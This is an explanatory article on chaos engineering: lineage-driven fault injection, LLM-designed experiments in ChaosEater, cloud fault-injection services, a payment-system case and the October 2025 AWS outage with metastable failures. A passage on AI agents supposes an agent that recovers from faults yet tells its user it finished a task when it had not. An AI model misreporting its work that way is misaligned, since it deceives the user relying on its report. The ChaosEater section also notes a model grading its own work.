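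The first version, Molly, simulated programs written in a research language. It either found a set of faults that broke the program or certified that none existed for the given inputs and run length. Alvaro and Tymon report that Molly reproduced a bug in Kafka, a widely used system for passing data between programs, which Kingsbury had first found by hand.

### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

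Netflix could not rewrite its software in a research language, so Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues adapted the method to its live service, using FIT to inject the faults (*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, 2016).

They used Netflix's records of which services took part in each request as the lineage. Each record shows only the path the request took, so the system had to discover the alternatives by experiment, as with the shop's database.

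The team also needed to know whether a request had succeeded. Some services returned "200 OK" even when the viewer saw an error, so the team used reports from viewers' devices instead of response codes. Some injected faults stopped those reports too, so the team treated a missing report as a failure. To filter out false alarms, they tried each set of faults on several requests and counted a bug only if more than 75% of the requests failed.

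Repeating a request was harder because the software and data change constantly, and sending a request twice may alter a customer's account. The team instead grouped requests that use the same set of services and treated the next customer's request in a group as a repeat of the last one. Zuul has to label a request before any service has handled it, so a machine-learning program predicted the group from details such as the web address and type of device.

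The main test was "App Boot", the request that loads the Netflix application and the first list of videos. It involves dozens of services and hundreds of points where a fault could occur, and Alvaro and colleagues estimated that these faults could be combined in roughly 2¹⁰⁰ ways. In one early experiment, the fault-injection system broke a cache that holds the finished list of videos. Viewers saw no error, because other services rebuilt the list. From then on, the system broke that cache only together with one of the services that had rebuilt the list.

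The search ended after just under 200 experiments. It had found 11 new critical failures that could stop people from watching, several of which required a combination of faults. The Register's *Netflix picks up Molly at university, scores harsh character assessment* (2016) reported five problems and Alvaro and Andrus reported six, presumably because the system was still finding more when these earlier accounts were written.

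Comparing 200 experiments with 2¹⁰⁰ overstates the method's advantage, because nobody would try every combination. A more realistic comparison is with a tester who breaks each point once. For App Boot, that would take a few hundred experiments and would probably have found those of the 11 failures that needed only one fault. The advantage of using lineage is that it can find the remaining failures, which a one-at-a-time search can't. Alvaro and colleagues don't say exactly how many there were, and they didn't run a random search or ask an expert for comparison.

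### What the formula leaves out

Lineage-driven injection assumes that a path that worked once will work again under the same faults. Alvaro and Tymon call this a shortcoming, because timing varies in any system spread over many machines. Adding timing to the search makes it much larger. *SequenceFI* (2026) counts the possible experiments when a fault must follow a particular sequence of three events. Even with simplifying assumptions, there are about 207,600 for Online Boutique, a small demonstration shop, and 4.04 million for Train Ticket, a larger test system.

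The formula also leaves out load. When Amazon's caches failed around 2001, every web server queried the database and the database locked up. If a lineage-driven test had broken the cache for only a few requests, the database would have answered them, and the test would have recorded it as a working alternative even though it couldn't handle the full load.

Each component in the formula either works or fails, but a real one can fail in several ways. Alvaro and Tymon argue that this matters less than it seems because, whatever the cause, the effect on the calling service is an error, a corrupted reply or a delay. They think unit tests can cover errors and corrupted replies, and they conjecture that injecting only delays between services would expose most of the remaining bugs. Netflix's experience gives some reason for doubt. Its calling services had handled an injected error but not an empty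 list of servers, and a unit test for the empty list would have helped only if somebody had thought to write one.

*Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) objects that the method treats every candidate set of faults as equally important and searches each kind of request separately. The first criticism is fair. Alvaro and colleagues themselves wanted to use records of how often components fail to test the most likely faults first. But such records can be misleading. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which injects faults into the tools of AI agents, takes its mix of faults from public reports and warns that the result is a stress test rather than a certification, because reporting is biased.

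Testers have good reason to search each kind of request separately, because a result from one may not hold for another. In *FastFI*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke the recommendation service in Online Boutique. The product and shopping-cart pages failed, but the checkout still worked because it handled the error differently.

Solving the formula can become a bottleneck. If a request has four alternative paths with no services in common and 30 calls on each, a smallest solution takes one call from each path, so there are 30⁴, or 810,000, smallest solutions. Tan and colleagues found that a general-purpose solver needed more than 45 hours for a formula of this size. The bottleneck affects few requests. In an hour of records from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 4% of the distinct requests made more than 30 calls.

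Their own program, FastFI, uses a search designed for these formulas. It tries single faults first and moves to larger sets only after it has run out of smaller ones. For the checkout page of Online Boutique, with six copies of each service, it cut the number of injections from 413 to 106 and the total time from nearly seven hours to 48 minutes. It is easy to choose the wrong limit in advance for the number of faults in a set. On the cart page, with four copies of each service, 338 injections with a limit of three faults found nothing. With a limit of four, 1,360 injections found all seven harmful sets, and with a limit of six, it took 18,919 to find the same seven.

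These results show that FastFI is fast, but not that it finds surprising bugs. The test systems had almost no fallbacks, so Tan and colleagues created redundancy by running identical copies of each service. The cart page makes seven calls, and all seven harmful sets appeared once the limit reached the number of copies. Each set presumably consisted of every copy of one service, so an engineer could have listed them all without a search.

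### Experiments designed by language models

Monocle and lineage-driven injection choose the fault, but people still decide what counts as normal and repair what breaks. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri (2025), in *ChaosEater*, gave these jobs to language models as well. Their system, built at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, works on software that runs on Kubernetes, a program that starts and supervises services according to configuration files. A series of model calls, each with its own instructions, carries out the experiment:

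1. Read the configuration files and list possible weaknesses.
2. Choose measurable steady states, such as the number of running copies of a service. Measure the current values, set thresholds that the system now meets, and write a script to check each one.
3. Invent a scenario, such as a Black Friday sale or a cyberattack, and translate it into faults that Chaos Mesh, an existing injection tool, can cause.
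4. Schedule the checks before, during and after the faults, and let Chaos Mesh run them.
5. If a check fails, diagnose the cause, rewrite the configuration and repeat the experiment until every check passes.

Kikuta and colleagues tried ChaosEater on two systems with planted weaknesses, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was a single Nginx web server that they had configured never to restart after a crash. The other was Sock Shop, a demonstration shop with 29 configuration files, in which every service except the front end had two copies. They ran each system five times. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports these results:

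| | Nginx | Sock Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one cycle | $0.21 | $0.84 |
| Time | 11 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Runs that repaired the configuration | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The cost is low, though Kikuta and colleagues had no figures for engineers doing the same work. The tasks were also easy, because both weaknesses are visible in the configuration files, where a simple program could have found them without breaking anything. On systems that were already fairly resilient, ChaosEater found no new hidden problems in a single cycle, and its developers rated it as equal to an engineer at best. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the models of late 2026, which may well do better.

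The scripts determine whether the hypothesis holds. This is better than asking a model for its opinion because a script applies the same test every time and an engineer can read it. But a model wrote the scripts and set the thresholds to fit the system as it was. If the shop already displayed wrong prices, a check based on its current behaviour could accept them. The unrepaired Sock Shop run shows a related problem. ChaosEater leaves a system unchanged only when every check passes, so in that run the model had set a test that the shop could pass with its single front end still in place. Kikuta and colleagues counted the cycle as valid, and the procedure was valid, but an owner who read only the result might have thought the shop was safe.

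Two outside engineers and three language models then reviewed one run for each system. All of them gave every phase at least 3 out of 5, the threshold for a positive rating. The sample is small, and one of the models, GPT-4o, was grading its own work. Some reviewers suggested more complicated scenarios, in which one fault affects several services indirectly.

ChaosEater needs less preparation than the other methods because it doesn't require traffic history or records of past requests. It relies on the configuration files, a few measurements and whatever the model has learned about how systems fail. The files list the services but don't show how the code in one service handles an error from another. Yuan and colleagues found most of the catastrophic bugs in this kind of error handling. Kikuta and colleagues restrict ChaosEater to development systems for security reasons. Before using it in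 production, they would want tighter control of the blast radius and a separate system to monitor it.

A model can also get a good rating for each experiment while repeatedly testing for the same few failures. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) addresses this by comparing which failures different models and prompts expose, using 663 generated tests from 38 runs. The tests send abnormal inputs to working services, much as Ballista did with operating systems, rather than breaking the services themselves. The same comparison would be useful for chaos experiments, because using ten models instead of one adds little if they all propose stopping the front end.

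## Fault-injection services sold by cloud providers

Cloud providers now sell fault injection as a service. Netflix, Google and Facebook wrote their own tools, but Netflix's programme took four full-time engineers, more than most companies can spare. Customers also lack the provider's access to much of the equipment they rent. They can switch off their own servers, but not the power in a data centre or the machinery behind a database that the provider runs for them. Google Cloud's *Fault Injection Testing overview* says this makes the loss of a zone or region difficult or impossible for customers to imitate fully.

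Werner Vogels, the chief technology officer of AWS, described the company's fault-injection service in December 2020, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches Managed Chaos Engineering Service* (2021). AWS released it in March 2021 as Fault Injection Simulator (AWS, 2021) and has since renamed it Fault Injection Service (FIS). Customers pay for each minute a fault runs, as Jeff Barr of AWS explained at the launch.

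### An experiment from template to stop

Customers of AWS Fault Injection Service (FIS) describe each experiment in a template. The template lists the faults to cause, called actions, and the servers, databases or networks to disrupt, called targets. It also includes a role, a set of permissions that limits what FIS can access. AWS advises large organisations to standardise these roles according to how much an experiment could affect.

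The template also contains stop conditions, which are a commercial version of ChAP's abort conditions. The customer defines the steady state and sets an alarm in CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service. If the alarm goes off, FIS stops the experiment. AWS suggests measuring response time, processor load or the number of retries, but processor load can fall when a service returns errors instead of doing its work, so the customer has to choose the measure carefully. A customer can also enter "none" and run the experiment without an automatic stop.

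AWS (2024) added a safety lever that works like Netflix's button for stopping every experiment. Each account has one lever per region. Engaging it stops all running experiments in that region and blocks new ones until somebody releases it, so a company can keep it engaged during a sale or an outage.

Customers can write their own templates or start from a ready-made scenario. AWS (2023) introduced one that imitates the loss of power in an availability zone. Suppose the online shop has 45 servers, 15 in each of three zones, and needs 30 of them at busy times. With the default settings in AWS's *AZ Availability*, the documentation for the scenario, the experiment would run as follows:

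1. The shop's engineers choose a zone and attach tags, which are short labels, to everything FIS may disrupt. The scenario has no stop condition, so they add an alarm on orders per minute.
2. FIS shuts down the 15 servers in the zone and makes requests for new servers there fail. It blocks the zone's network for two minutes, terminates its cache servers and, if the main database is in the zone, makes it fail over to another.
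3. After five minutes, FIS directs incoming traffic to the other two zones. In a real power cut AWS would do this itself, for customers who had enabled the feature, and it estimates that it would also take about five minutes.
4. After 30 minutes, FIS restarts the servers and lets traffic return. It leaves one storage volume unresponsive for another 30 minutes, because this happens to a very small share of servers after a real power cut.
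5. The experiment ends after about an hour, or earlier if the alarm goes off or an engineer stops it.

When an engineer stops an experiment early, FIS first completes any unfinished clean-up steps, according to AWS's *Stop an experiment*. These presumably include restarting the servers. Engineers can't resume a stopped experiment, but they can start a new one from the same template. FIS also cancels an experiment if AWS has to move traffic because of a real fault, according to AWS's *Precedence for zonal shifts*.

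### What FIS breaks and what it imitates

The power stays on throughout the experiment. Some of the damage is still real, as the table shows.

| Part of the system | In a real power cut | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Lose power | Receive a command to stop |
| New servers in the zone | Cannot start | Could start, but AWS returns a false "insufficient capacity" error |
| Network | Down until power returns | Blocked for two minutes |
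| Main database | Its server shuts down and another zone takes over | FIS orders the failover |
| Cache servers | Unavailable | Really terminated, with no replacements in the zone until the end |

Several of these differences make the experiment gentler than the real event. A stop command normally gives a server time to shut down cleanly, as Meta's first Power Storms did, but a power cut doesn't. AWS blocks the network for only two minutes because that is long enough for most applications to time out and look up new addresses. But if the shop depends on something in the zone that FIS has not stopped, it reconnects after two minutes, and engineers may mistake a serious dependency for a brief disruption.

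Missing tags can weaken the test further. By default, FIS skips any action that has no matching targets, so the experiment continues while a resource that engineers forgot to tag keeps running. Tags are also easy to get wrong. The text of the AWS documentation gives "ElasticacheImpact" as the default tag for caches, but the sample template on the same page targets "DisruptElasticache". A team that tagged its caches as the text says and used that template would test the loss of a zone with all its caches still running.

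The scenario also leaves out programs that run on Fargate, a service in which AWS manages the servers for the customer. Engineers therefore need to check which actions ran, and on which resources, before trusting a passing result.

AWS (2025) added two scenarios for partial disruptions, which it says are more common than complete outages and can be harder to detect. One slows applications within a single zone, a fault similar to the slow recommendation service that filled up the shop's web servers.

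In August 2026, AWS also began to recommend tests (AWS, 2026). Its Resilience Hub examines a customer's architecture and settings, proposes experiments, runs them through FIS and reports a pass or a fail. This saves customers some of the work of choosing faults, but the result still depends on their alarms and recovery-time targets.

### Services from Microsoft and Google

Microsoft sells a similar service, Azure Chaos Studio, and also charges by the minute. Its first public preview offered more than 25 faults, according to Microsoft, and customers combined them into experiments themselves. In 2026 Microsoft released a preview of Workspaces, a version built around complete outages. The customer selects a group of resources, and Chaos Studio identifies them and suggests scenarios that apply to them.

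Some of the scenarios resemble outages described earlier. "Cache Stampede" empties a cache, restarts the database and crashes a web process, much like what happened at Amazon around 2001. Another scenario disables the login service; a similar failure locked out most teams in Google's earthquake drill. A third blocks the lookup of network names, as happened when Facebook became unreachable in 2021. When Microsoft announced the preview, it had only planned the scenario for the partial failure of a zone.

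Each Workspace acts under its own identity, and customers limit the blast radius by giving that identity permission to change only certain resources. This limit matters more now that Microsoft has released a connection through which AI agents can set up a Workspace and run a scenario without a person involved.

In its announcement, Microsoft promises that the reports will explain how the recovery went and where the application behaved unexpectedly. In its documentation, Microsoft describes them as a record of which actions ran, how long they took and whether they succeeded, and tells customers to use their own monitoring to check that the application recovered. An action marked "succeeded" means that Chaos Studio caused the fault, but the application may still have failed. Microsoft aimed to release Workspaces fully in late 2026, but said the date could change.

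Google is further behind, having opened a preview of Fault Injection Testing on 26 June 2026 to customers who request access (Google Cloud, *Fault Injection Testing release notes*, 2026). *Simplify your resilience testing strategy with Fault Injection Testing* (Owen, 2026) describes two faults. One makes a database fail over to its standby in another zone, and the other adds delays and errors to traffic through a load balancer. Google's documentation presents testing for the loss of zones and regions as a main purpose of the service, but neither fault shuts down a zone. Google also advises customers not to use the preview in production.

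As a precaution, Google's service performs a dry run before it injects any faults, checking permissions and listing every resource the experiment will affect. An engineer who read such a list before the power-cut experiment would notice that the caches were missing from it.

Companies can also use free tools that inject faults into software running on Kubernetes. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes two of them, Chaos Mesh and LitmusChaos. Chaos Mesh, which ChaosEater uses, can disrupt programs, networks, storage and clocks, and LitmusChaos has a similar range. Both tools work with any provider but generally can't reach equipment that only the provider controls.

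### Weekly practice runs

AWS also offers zonal autoshift, which moves a customer's traffic out of a zone when AWS detects a problem there. Customers who enable it must accept practice runs, in which AWS moves traffic out of a healthy zone for 30 minutes and then back. According to AWS's *How zonal autoshift and practice runs work*, these happen about once a week for each resource, such as a load balancer.

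Customers must set at least one outcome alarm, which ends the run and marks it as failed if performance suffers. This is stricter than FIS, where stop conditions are optional, though customers still choose what the alarm measures. They can add blocking alarms that prevent a run from starting during an incident. AWS also checks whether capacity is balanced across the zones and reports a separate result if it isn't.

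The main purpose of a practice run is to confirm that the remaining zones can carry the load. AWS's *Best practices when you configure zonal autoshift* uses the same numbers as the shop, 45 servers of which 30 must be enough. If the shop had tried to save money by running only 36 servers, 12 in each zone, a practice run would leave it with 24. Its alarm should go off if the run took place at a busy time, but the shop would pass at night, when 20 servers might be enough.

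A practice run changes the address that new users receive, so users who are already connected may keep using the old zone. AWS suggests limiting how long connections stay open, for example to 300 seconds. A shorter limit clears the zone faster but makes users reconnect more often.

Programs elsewhere can keep calling services inside the zone because it is healthy. AWS acknowledges on its operations blog that moving traffic away from a healthy zone does not reveal these dependencies, and it recommends the power-cut scenario to find them. Dropbox found one such dependency only when it unplugged a building.

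### Fault injection in a payment system

InfoQ's *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems* (2026) gives a detailed account of such tests from the customer's side. It doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check its figures. The programs ran on Elastic Container Service (ECS), which starts copies of a program, called tasks, and replaces those that fail.

One experiment stopped a task in a system that handled 400 transactions a second. Other programs found the task by looking up its network address, and each lookup was valid for 60 seconds. The engineers expected all traffic to move to healthy tasks within that time, but it took 93 seconds because two further caches had kept the old address. One was part of Java, the platform the programs ran on, and commonly holds an address for 30 seconds.

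The article's estimate that about 37,000 requests went to the dead address counts all the traffic the system received in 93 seconds, so it is right only if every request was meant for the stopped task. The article's sample settings run six tasks. If the traffic was divided evenly among them, about 6,200 requests would have gone to the dead address.

The engineers reduced both the address lifetime and the Java setting to ten seconds. The article recommends that callers switch within ten seconds, but two caches in a row can each hold an address for that long, so the switch might still take 20 seconds. The article doesn't report a second measurement.

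In another experiment, the engineers added half a second to each database response. The application made up to three attempts per call, with growing, randomised pauses between them, and its use of database connections rose to 2.4 times the normal level. The article attributes the increase to the retries, but slow responses also occupy connections for longer even without retries. To separate the two effects, the engineers would have needed to repeat the test with retries turned off.

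The engineers were most surprised by the result of a simulated zone failure. They expected ECS to start replacement tasks in healthy zones, but it kept starting them in the damaged zone, where they failed again, and the service lost a third of its capacity. The article's summary attributes this loop to a feature called zone rebalancing. The main text instead attributes it to the lack of a rule for spreading tasks across zones, and describes turning on rebalancing as part of the repair. The main text is more convincing because it includes the changed setting. The engineers also made sure that two zones could carry the full load.

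The AWS power-cut scenario might not have revealed the loop, because it blocks requests for new servers in the affected zone, whereas these tasks could start and then failed. A test of a slow or damaged zone is closer to what happened.

### When stopping does not undo the harm

The most serious finding involved settlement, the step in which money moves between institutions. A nightly job settled about 50,000 transactions in 75 seconds on a Spot server, which AWS rents out cheaply but can take back at two minutes' notice. The engineers simulated AWS taking the server back 58 seconds into the job. Afterwards, the company's database listed 14,000 transactions as "settlement initiated", but the clearing house had no record of them.

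The recovery software recognised only two states, fully settled and not started. It could not determine whether to resend the 14,000 transactions and risk paying twice, or leave them and risk not paying at all. Staff needed six hours to sort them out by hand.

The company moved the job to servers that AWS does not take back. This makes an interruption less likely, but a crash at the same moment could cause the same confusion, and the article mentions no change to the recovery software. A more complete fix would be to make the submissions idempotent, so that the job could safely resend them. It is also unclear why the job was cut off, since it takes less time to run than the two minutes' notice AWS gives.

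A stop condition limits how many more transactions a fault affects, but it doesn't fix those already affected. A payment may be authorised but not yet collected, collected but not settled, or settled but not matched against the records, and restarting a server doesn't reveal which. At Netflix, a viewer whose video fails to start can usually press play again once the experiment ends, so most of the harm ends with it. In the settlement test, the work that followed a momentary interruption took most of a working day.

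The number of servers is also a poor measure of the blast radius here, because a single settlement task may handle thousands of transactions. The article therefore recommends choosing targets by their role in a payment, and stopping an experiment when too many transactions fail or when the oldest unresolved one has been pending too long.

The article also recommends starting slowly. Engineers first run the experiments on a test copy with artificial traffic, then on production services that aren't involved in payments, such as reporting. They next test backup payment services, usually between 3 and 5 a.m., and only then the main ones. Most teams take six to twelve months to get that far. Like running Chaos Monkey only during office hours, testing at night can miss weaknesses that appear only under heavy load. Security standards and banking rules also generally require formal approval for each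 production test. The article concedes that for a small company with a simple system, the findings may not justify this paperwork.

### Whether customers become more reliable

Google says that the American bank KeyBank and the drug company Servier are using its preview, and AWS has published success stories about the payments company PayerMax and the software company Honeycomb. Engineers also describe chaos engineering themselves, as in the USENIX talk *Executing Chaos Engineering in Production at a Critical Financial Institution*, whose speakers include a reliability manager at the Brazilian bank Bradesco. These examples show that banks and payment companies are willing to use the technique, but they are little evidence of how many customers use it regularly or how many outages it prevents.

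Providers choose which success stories to publish and are unlikely to feature a customer whose tests found nothing useful. In surveys by companies that sell these tools, respondents usually report their own results, and those who dislike the product have less reason to answer. Even if the teams that test most often report the fewest outages, they may also have more engineers, more spare servers and better monitoring.

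Odmark and colleagues show how misleading such comparisons can be, though in a different setting: an AI agent that repairs faults in Kubernetes. They tested whether the agent did better when it could read reports of past incidents. An early comparison suggested a 19% benefit, but this came from the selection of cases. In a controlled test with 60 runs, the average benefit was 3.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Their small early samples had also exaggerated effects about threefold.

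No public study appears to make the equivalent comparison for FIS or Chaos Studio. A company with many services could do so by testing a random half of them for a year and comparing later outages between the two halves. AWS records the result of each practice run, so it could also check whether customers who passed did better when a zone really failed.

The best evidence at present is the defects that the tests found. The payment engineers expected a 60-second failover and measured 93 seconds, and nobody had predicted the loop in the damaged zone. Both findings are useful even if nobody can say how many outages they prevented. But they support fault injection in general more than the paid services, because an engineer can stop one task and time the failover without FIS. The loss of a whole zone is much harder to imitate without the provider's help.

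### Advice for AI agents

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* now also recommends testing AI agents by using FIS to cause faults such as failed servers, broken network connections and throttling, in which a service limits how many requests it accepts. AWS advises customers to write down before each test which fallback the agent should use, how much its service may degrade and how quickly it should recover.

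AWS advises customers to run these tests at least once a month and block the release of any new version that fails. It also recommends testing whole tasks, because separate tests of each component can miss failures that arise between them. The operations team should hold a game day every three months. Unlike the *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, AWS recommends doing all this outside production. That caution is reasonable for agents that can send messages or spend money, because ending a test would not undo either.

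The faults in AWS's advice affect the servers and networks that an agent runs on. Microsoft says its scenarios can already test this infrastructure, but faults specific to AI are still to come. An agent could therefore switch to the right fallback and recover on time, as AWS recommends, and still tell its user that it had finished a task when it had not.

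## The October 2025 AWS outage and failures that sustain themselves

AWS, which sells fault injection to its customers, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that lasted fourteen and a half hours. It began with DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region, where Netflix had escaped a DynamoDB outage in 2015. Engineers repaired the database's addresses in just over two and a half hours. For most of the remaining time, AWS struggled with its own recovery systems. The internal details come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), which gives all times in Pacific time.

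### An old plan and an empty record

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. The lookup returns the addresses of load balancers. AWS constantly adds and removes load balancers, so it updates the DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers and the share of traffic each should get. Another program, the Enactor, copies the plan into DNS. Three Enactors run independently, each in a different availability zone, so that updates continue if a zone fails.

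On the night of 19 October, two Enactors, A and B, interfered with each other:

1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it to DynamoDB's records one by one. It was unusually slow and had to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. B took the newest, quickly applied it to every record, and started a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
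3. A reached the main record for the region and replaced B's new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. B's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force. At 11.48 p.m. the record became empty, and programs that relied on it could no longer connect to DynamoDB.
5. The deletion also left the automation in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair the record by hand.

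None of the Enactors had crashed. Running three copies protects against losing one, but this fault needed two working copies.

### Why the outage lasted until the afternoon

Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12.38 a.m. and restored all the records by 2.25, but by then a second system was failing. AWS's server manager keeps a lease on each physical machine, a temporary record that it manages that machine, and renews the lease with a check every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases had been slowly expiring since 11.48 p.m. Customers' existing servers kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

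When DynamoDB returned, the server manager tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, so the manager stayed busy but made no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies. At 4.14 they began to limit incoming work and restart the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5.28 the manager had renewed every lease.

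The program that distributes network settings to new servers then developed a large backlog, so servers started without a working connection. The system that checks the health of load balancers brought some of these servers into service too early. Its checks on healthy equipment alternated between failing and passing, so AWS's automation kept removing working capacity and putting it back. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays made the automation move traffic out of whole zones. At 9.36 a.m. engineers turned off that automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped. Server launches were fully back to normal at 1.50 p.m.

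The trigger, an empty DNS record, therefore lasted for less than a fifth of the outage. Fixing the race between the Enactors prevents a repeat of the trigger, but any other DynamoDB outage of similar length could presumably have caused the same collapse of the server manager. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race. It is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and building tests of how the server manager recovers.

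### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes metastable failure, in which a temporary trigger overloads a system and the system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the trigger has gone. AWS doesn't use the term, but the server manager's failure fits it well, since DynamoDB was back at 2.25 but the manager stayed stuck until engineers intervened. The backlog of network settings is a less certain case, because it may just have been a long queue.

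*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, 21 of them found by searching hundreds of public incident reports and one from inside Twitter. At least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the decade before the paper were metastable, including the one that Netflix escaped in 2015. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and surges in load about 35%. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted over three days.

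Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and many reports leave out the details needed to tell whether a failure sustained itself. Huang and colleagues therefore had to use their own judgement, and they marked some cases as only plausible. Their sample shows that many companies have had such failures, but not what share of all outages these failures cause.

### The arithmetic of retries

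Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Callers wait one second for an answer and make up to three attempts. If a fault stops the service for a minute, callers try each request three times, and the load rises to 2,400 attempts a second.

When the fault ends, the service can again handle 1,000 requests a second, but 2,400 are arriving, so the queue grows by 1,400 every second. A request with more than 1,000 others ahead of it waits for over a second, and its caller times out before the service reaches it. The service is now using its full capacity on requests that have already timed out. Because every request fails, each caller makes all three attempts, which keeps the load at 2,400 a second, although the service could easily handle the original 800.

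The overload persists because the long queue wastes the service's work. Retries alone would not sustain it. If the service immediately rejected whatever it couldn't handle, 1,000 of the 2,400 attempts would succeed and fewer callers would try again. Assuming every attempt has the same chance of success, the load would fall to about 1,540, then 1,180, then 940, which is within capacity.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AWS and two research institutions, simulates a smaller example. The server can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Callers wait five seconds for a reply and retry up to five times. After ten minutes at 15 requests a second, a server with a queue limit of 150 requests did not recover in the next half hour, while one with a limit of 35 did. Callers are still waiting when a full queue of 35 clears after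 3.5 seconds, but they have timed out before a full queue of 150 clears after 15 seconds.

Huang and colleagues give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone:

safe load = C / (w_L × w_C)

C is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the system's reactions can multiply its load, and w_C is the largest factor by which they can divide its capacity. In the first example the limit is 1,000/3, or about 333 requests a second. A service that receives 800 is therefore vulnerable, though a fault must still cut its capacity by at least 200 requests a second to overload it. Allowing two attempts instead of three raises the safe load to 500. Most companies accept some vulnerability, because avoiding it in this example would mean leaving two thirds of the capacity idle.

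Retries multiply when several layers make them, as in Amazon's five-layer example. With three layers making three attempts each, one request can become 27 calls. An engineer writing for DZone describes an order system whose inventory service slowed from 0.2 to about 1.2 seconds on its slowest calls. The layers above began to retry, which turned each customer's click into between nine and 27 calls and brought down a service that had only been slow.

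### Tests that might have found the weaknesses

AWS hasn't said which of these failures it had tested for. The table lists tests suggested by the sequence of events, each alongside an easier test that the same system would probably have passed.

| Weakness | Test that could expose it | Easier test that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| An old plan can replace a new one | Delay one Enactor until another has applied a newer plan and begun its clean-up | Shut down one Enactor |
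| The automation can't repair an empty record | Delete the plan in force | Delete a plan that is not in use |
| The server manager collapses when too many leases expire | Cut it off from DynamoDB for hours at full scale, then reconnect it | Cut it off for a few minutes, or test a small copy |
| Health checks remove working capacity | Delay the network settings of new servers | Shut down a server, which the checks correctly report |

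The first two tests could run on a simulated DNS without risk to customers. They are hard to think of, and the first also depends on exact timing. If A had written its old plan slightly earlier, B would have overwritten it. If A had tried slightly later, B's clean-up would have deleted the plan before A could apply it.

The server manager is harder to test because its weakness depends on scale. Suppose it can renew 100 leases a second and each attempt times out after a minute. It could recover from 5,000 expired leases in 50 seconds. With 50,000, the last would wait more than eight minutes, and most attempts would time out before the manager reached them. A test copy with a tenth of the machines would recover every time.

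Small differences can decide the result even at the right scale. Huang and colleagues ran a database on three servers under a steady load of about 6,200 requests a second, with each request retried up to four times. When they cut the main server's processing power by 78% for ten seconds, the database recovered. When they cut it by 80%, the database stayed overloaded for the rest of the 500-second run and did about 90% less useful work. It recovered from the 80% cut if the cut lasted nine seconds instead of ten, or if the load was 30% lower. An engineer who ran only one of the three milder tests would have concluded that the database was safe.

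The type of fault a test injects also matters. During the outage, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. The site was designed to keep working if the system that supplies account details failed to answer, so it would have passed a test that switched that system off. But during the outage the system answered with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

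### Why companies rarely run them

Isaacs and colleagues think it isn't feasible to find metastable failures by testing alone, because there are too many combinations of settings and traffic. A stress test on a real service takes hours, and engineers have to write scripts, get permissions and clean up afterwards. The researchers therefore start with a mathematical model that runs in seconds, then check its predictions in a simulation, on a dummy service and finally on the real one. They were already applying the method to AWS's control systems in May 2025, five months before the outage, but they don't say whether these included the server manager.

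The tests are also dangerous because a metastable failure continues after engineers stop the experiment. In most chaos experiments, an abort condition limits the harm because the harm ends soon after the fault does. Huang and colleagues describe a test at Twitter in which engineers raised the load on an important service on a busy day. Its queue grew, and the program spent more time clearing unused data from memory, which slowed it further. The engineers reduced the load to its pre-test level, but the success rate kept falling, and the service recovered only after they restarted it.

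A smaller experiment avoids the danger but, like Netflix's experiments on 1% of users, may add too little load to cause the failure. AWS's customers can't run the larger test. AWS Fault Injection Service can simulate a shortage of new servers for one customer, but it doesn't overload the system that assigns the servers.

### Whether drills shorten recovery

Drills may still help with unpredicted failures by teaching engineers how to recover. After DynamoDB came back, AWS engineers took 109 minutes to begin the restarts that freed the server manager. AWS says they proceeded carefully because they had no established procedure. Recovery took 74 minutes once the restarts began. A team that had practised recovering from failures would probably have started the restarts sooner.

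Drills can practise some recovery steps that are the same for most metastable failures. In over half of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied, engineers had to reduce the load, but it is hard to know how far to reduce it without understanding what sustains the overload. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises dropping part of the traffic, including retries, before it reaches the overloaded system. Facebook had never rehearsed the loss of its backbone before its October 2021 outage, but it credited its drills with teaching engineers to restore the load gradually. Engineers who run services at AWS told Isaacs and colleagues that being able to cause even one metastable failure on demand would be valuable.

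This evidence is indirect. No public study appears to compare the recovery times of teams that had rehearsed such a failure with those of teams that had not.

### AI agents as on-call operators

On-call engineers handle the failures that a company's automation can't. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should take over as first responders. He writes that companies set their alerts to ignore weak signals because engineers' attention is scarce. An agent could investigate every signal, fix what it can, and page a human only for new problems, with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a product that does this.

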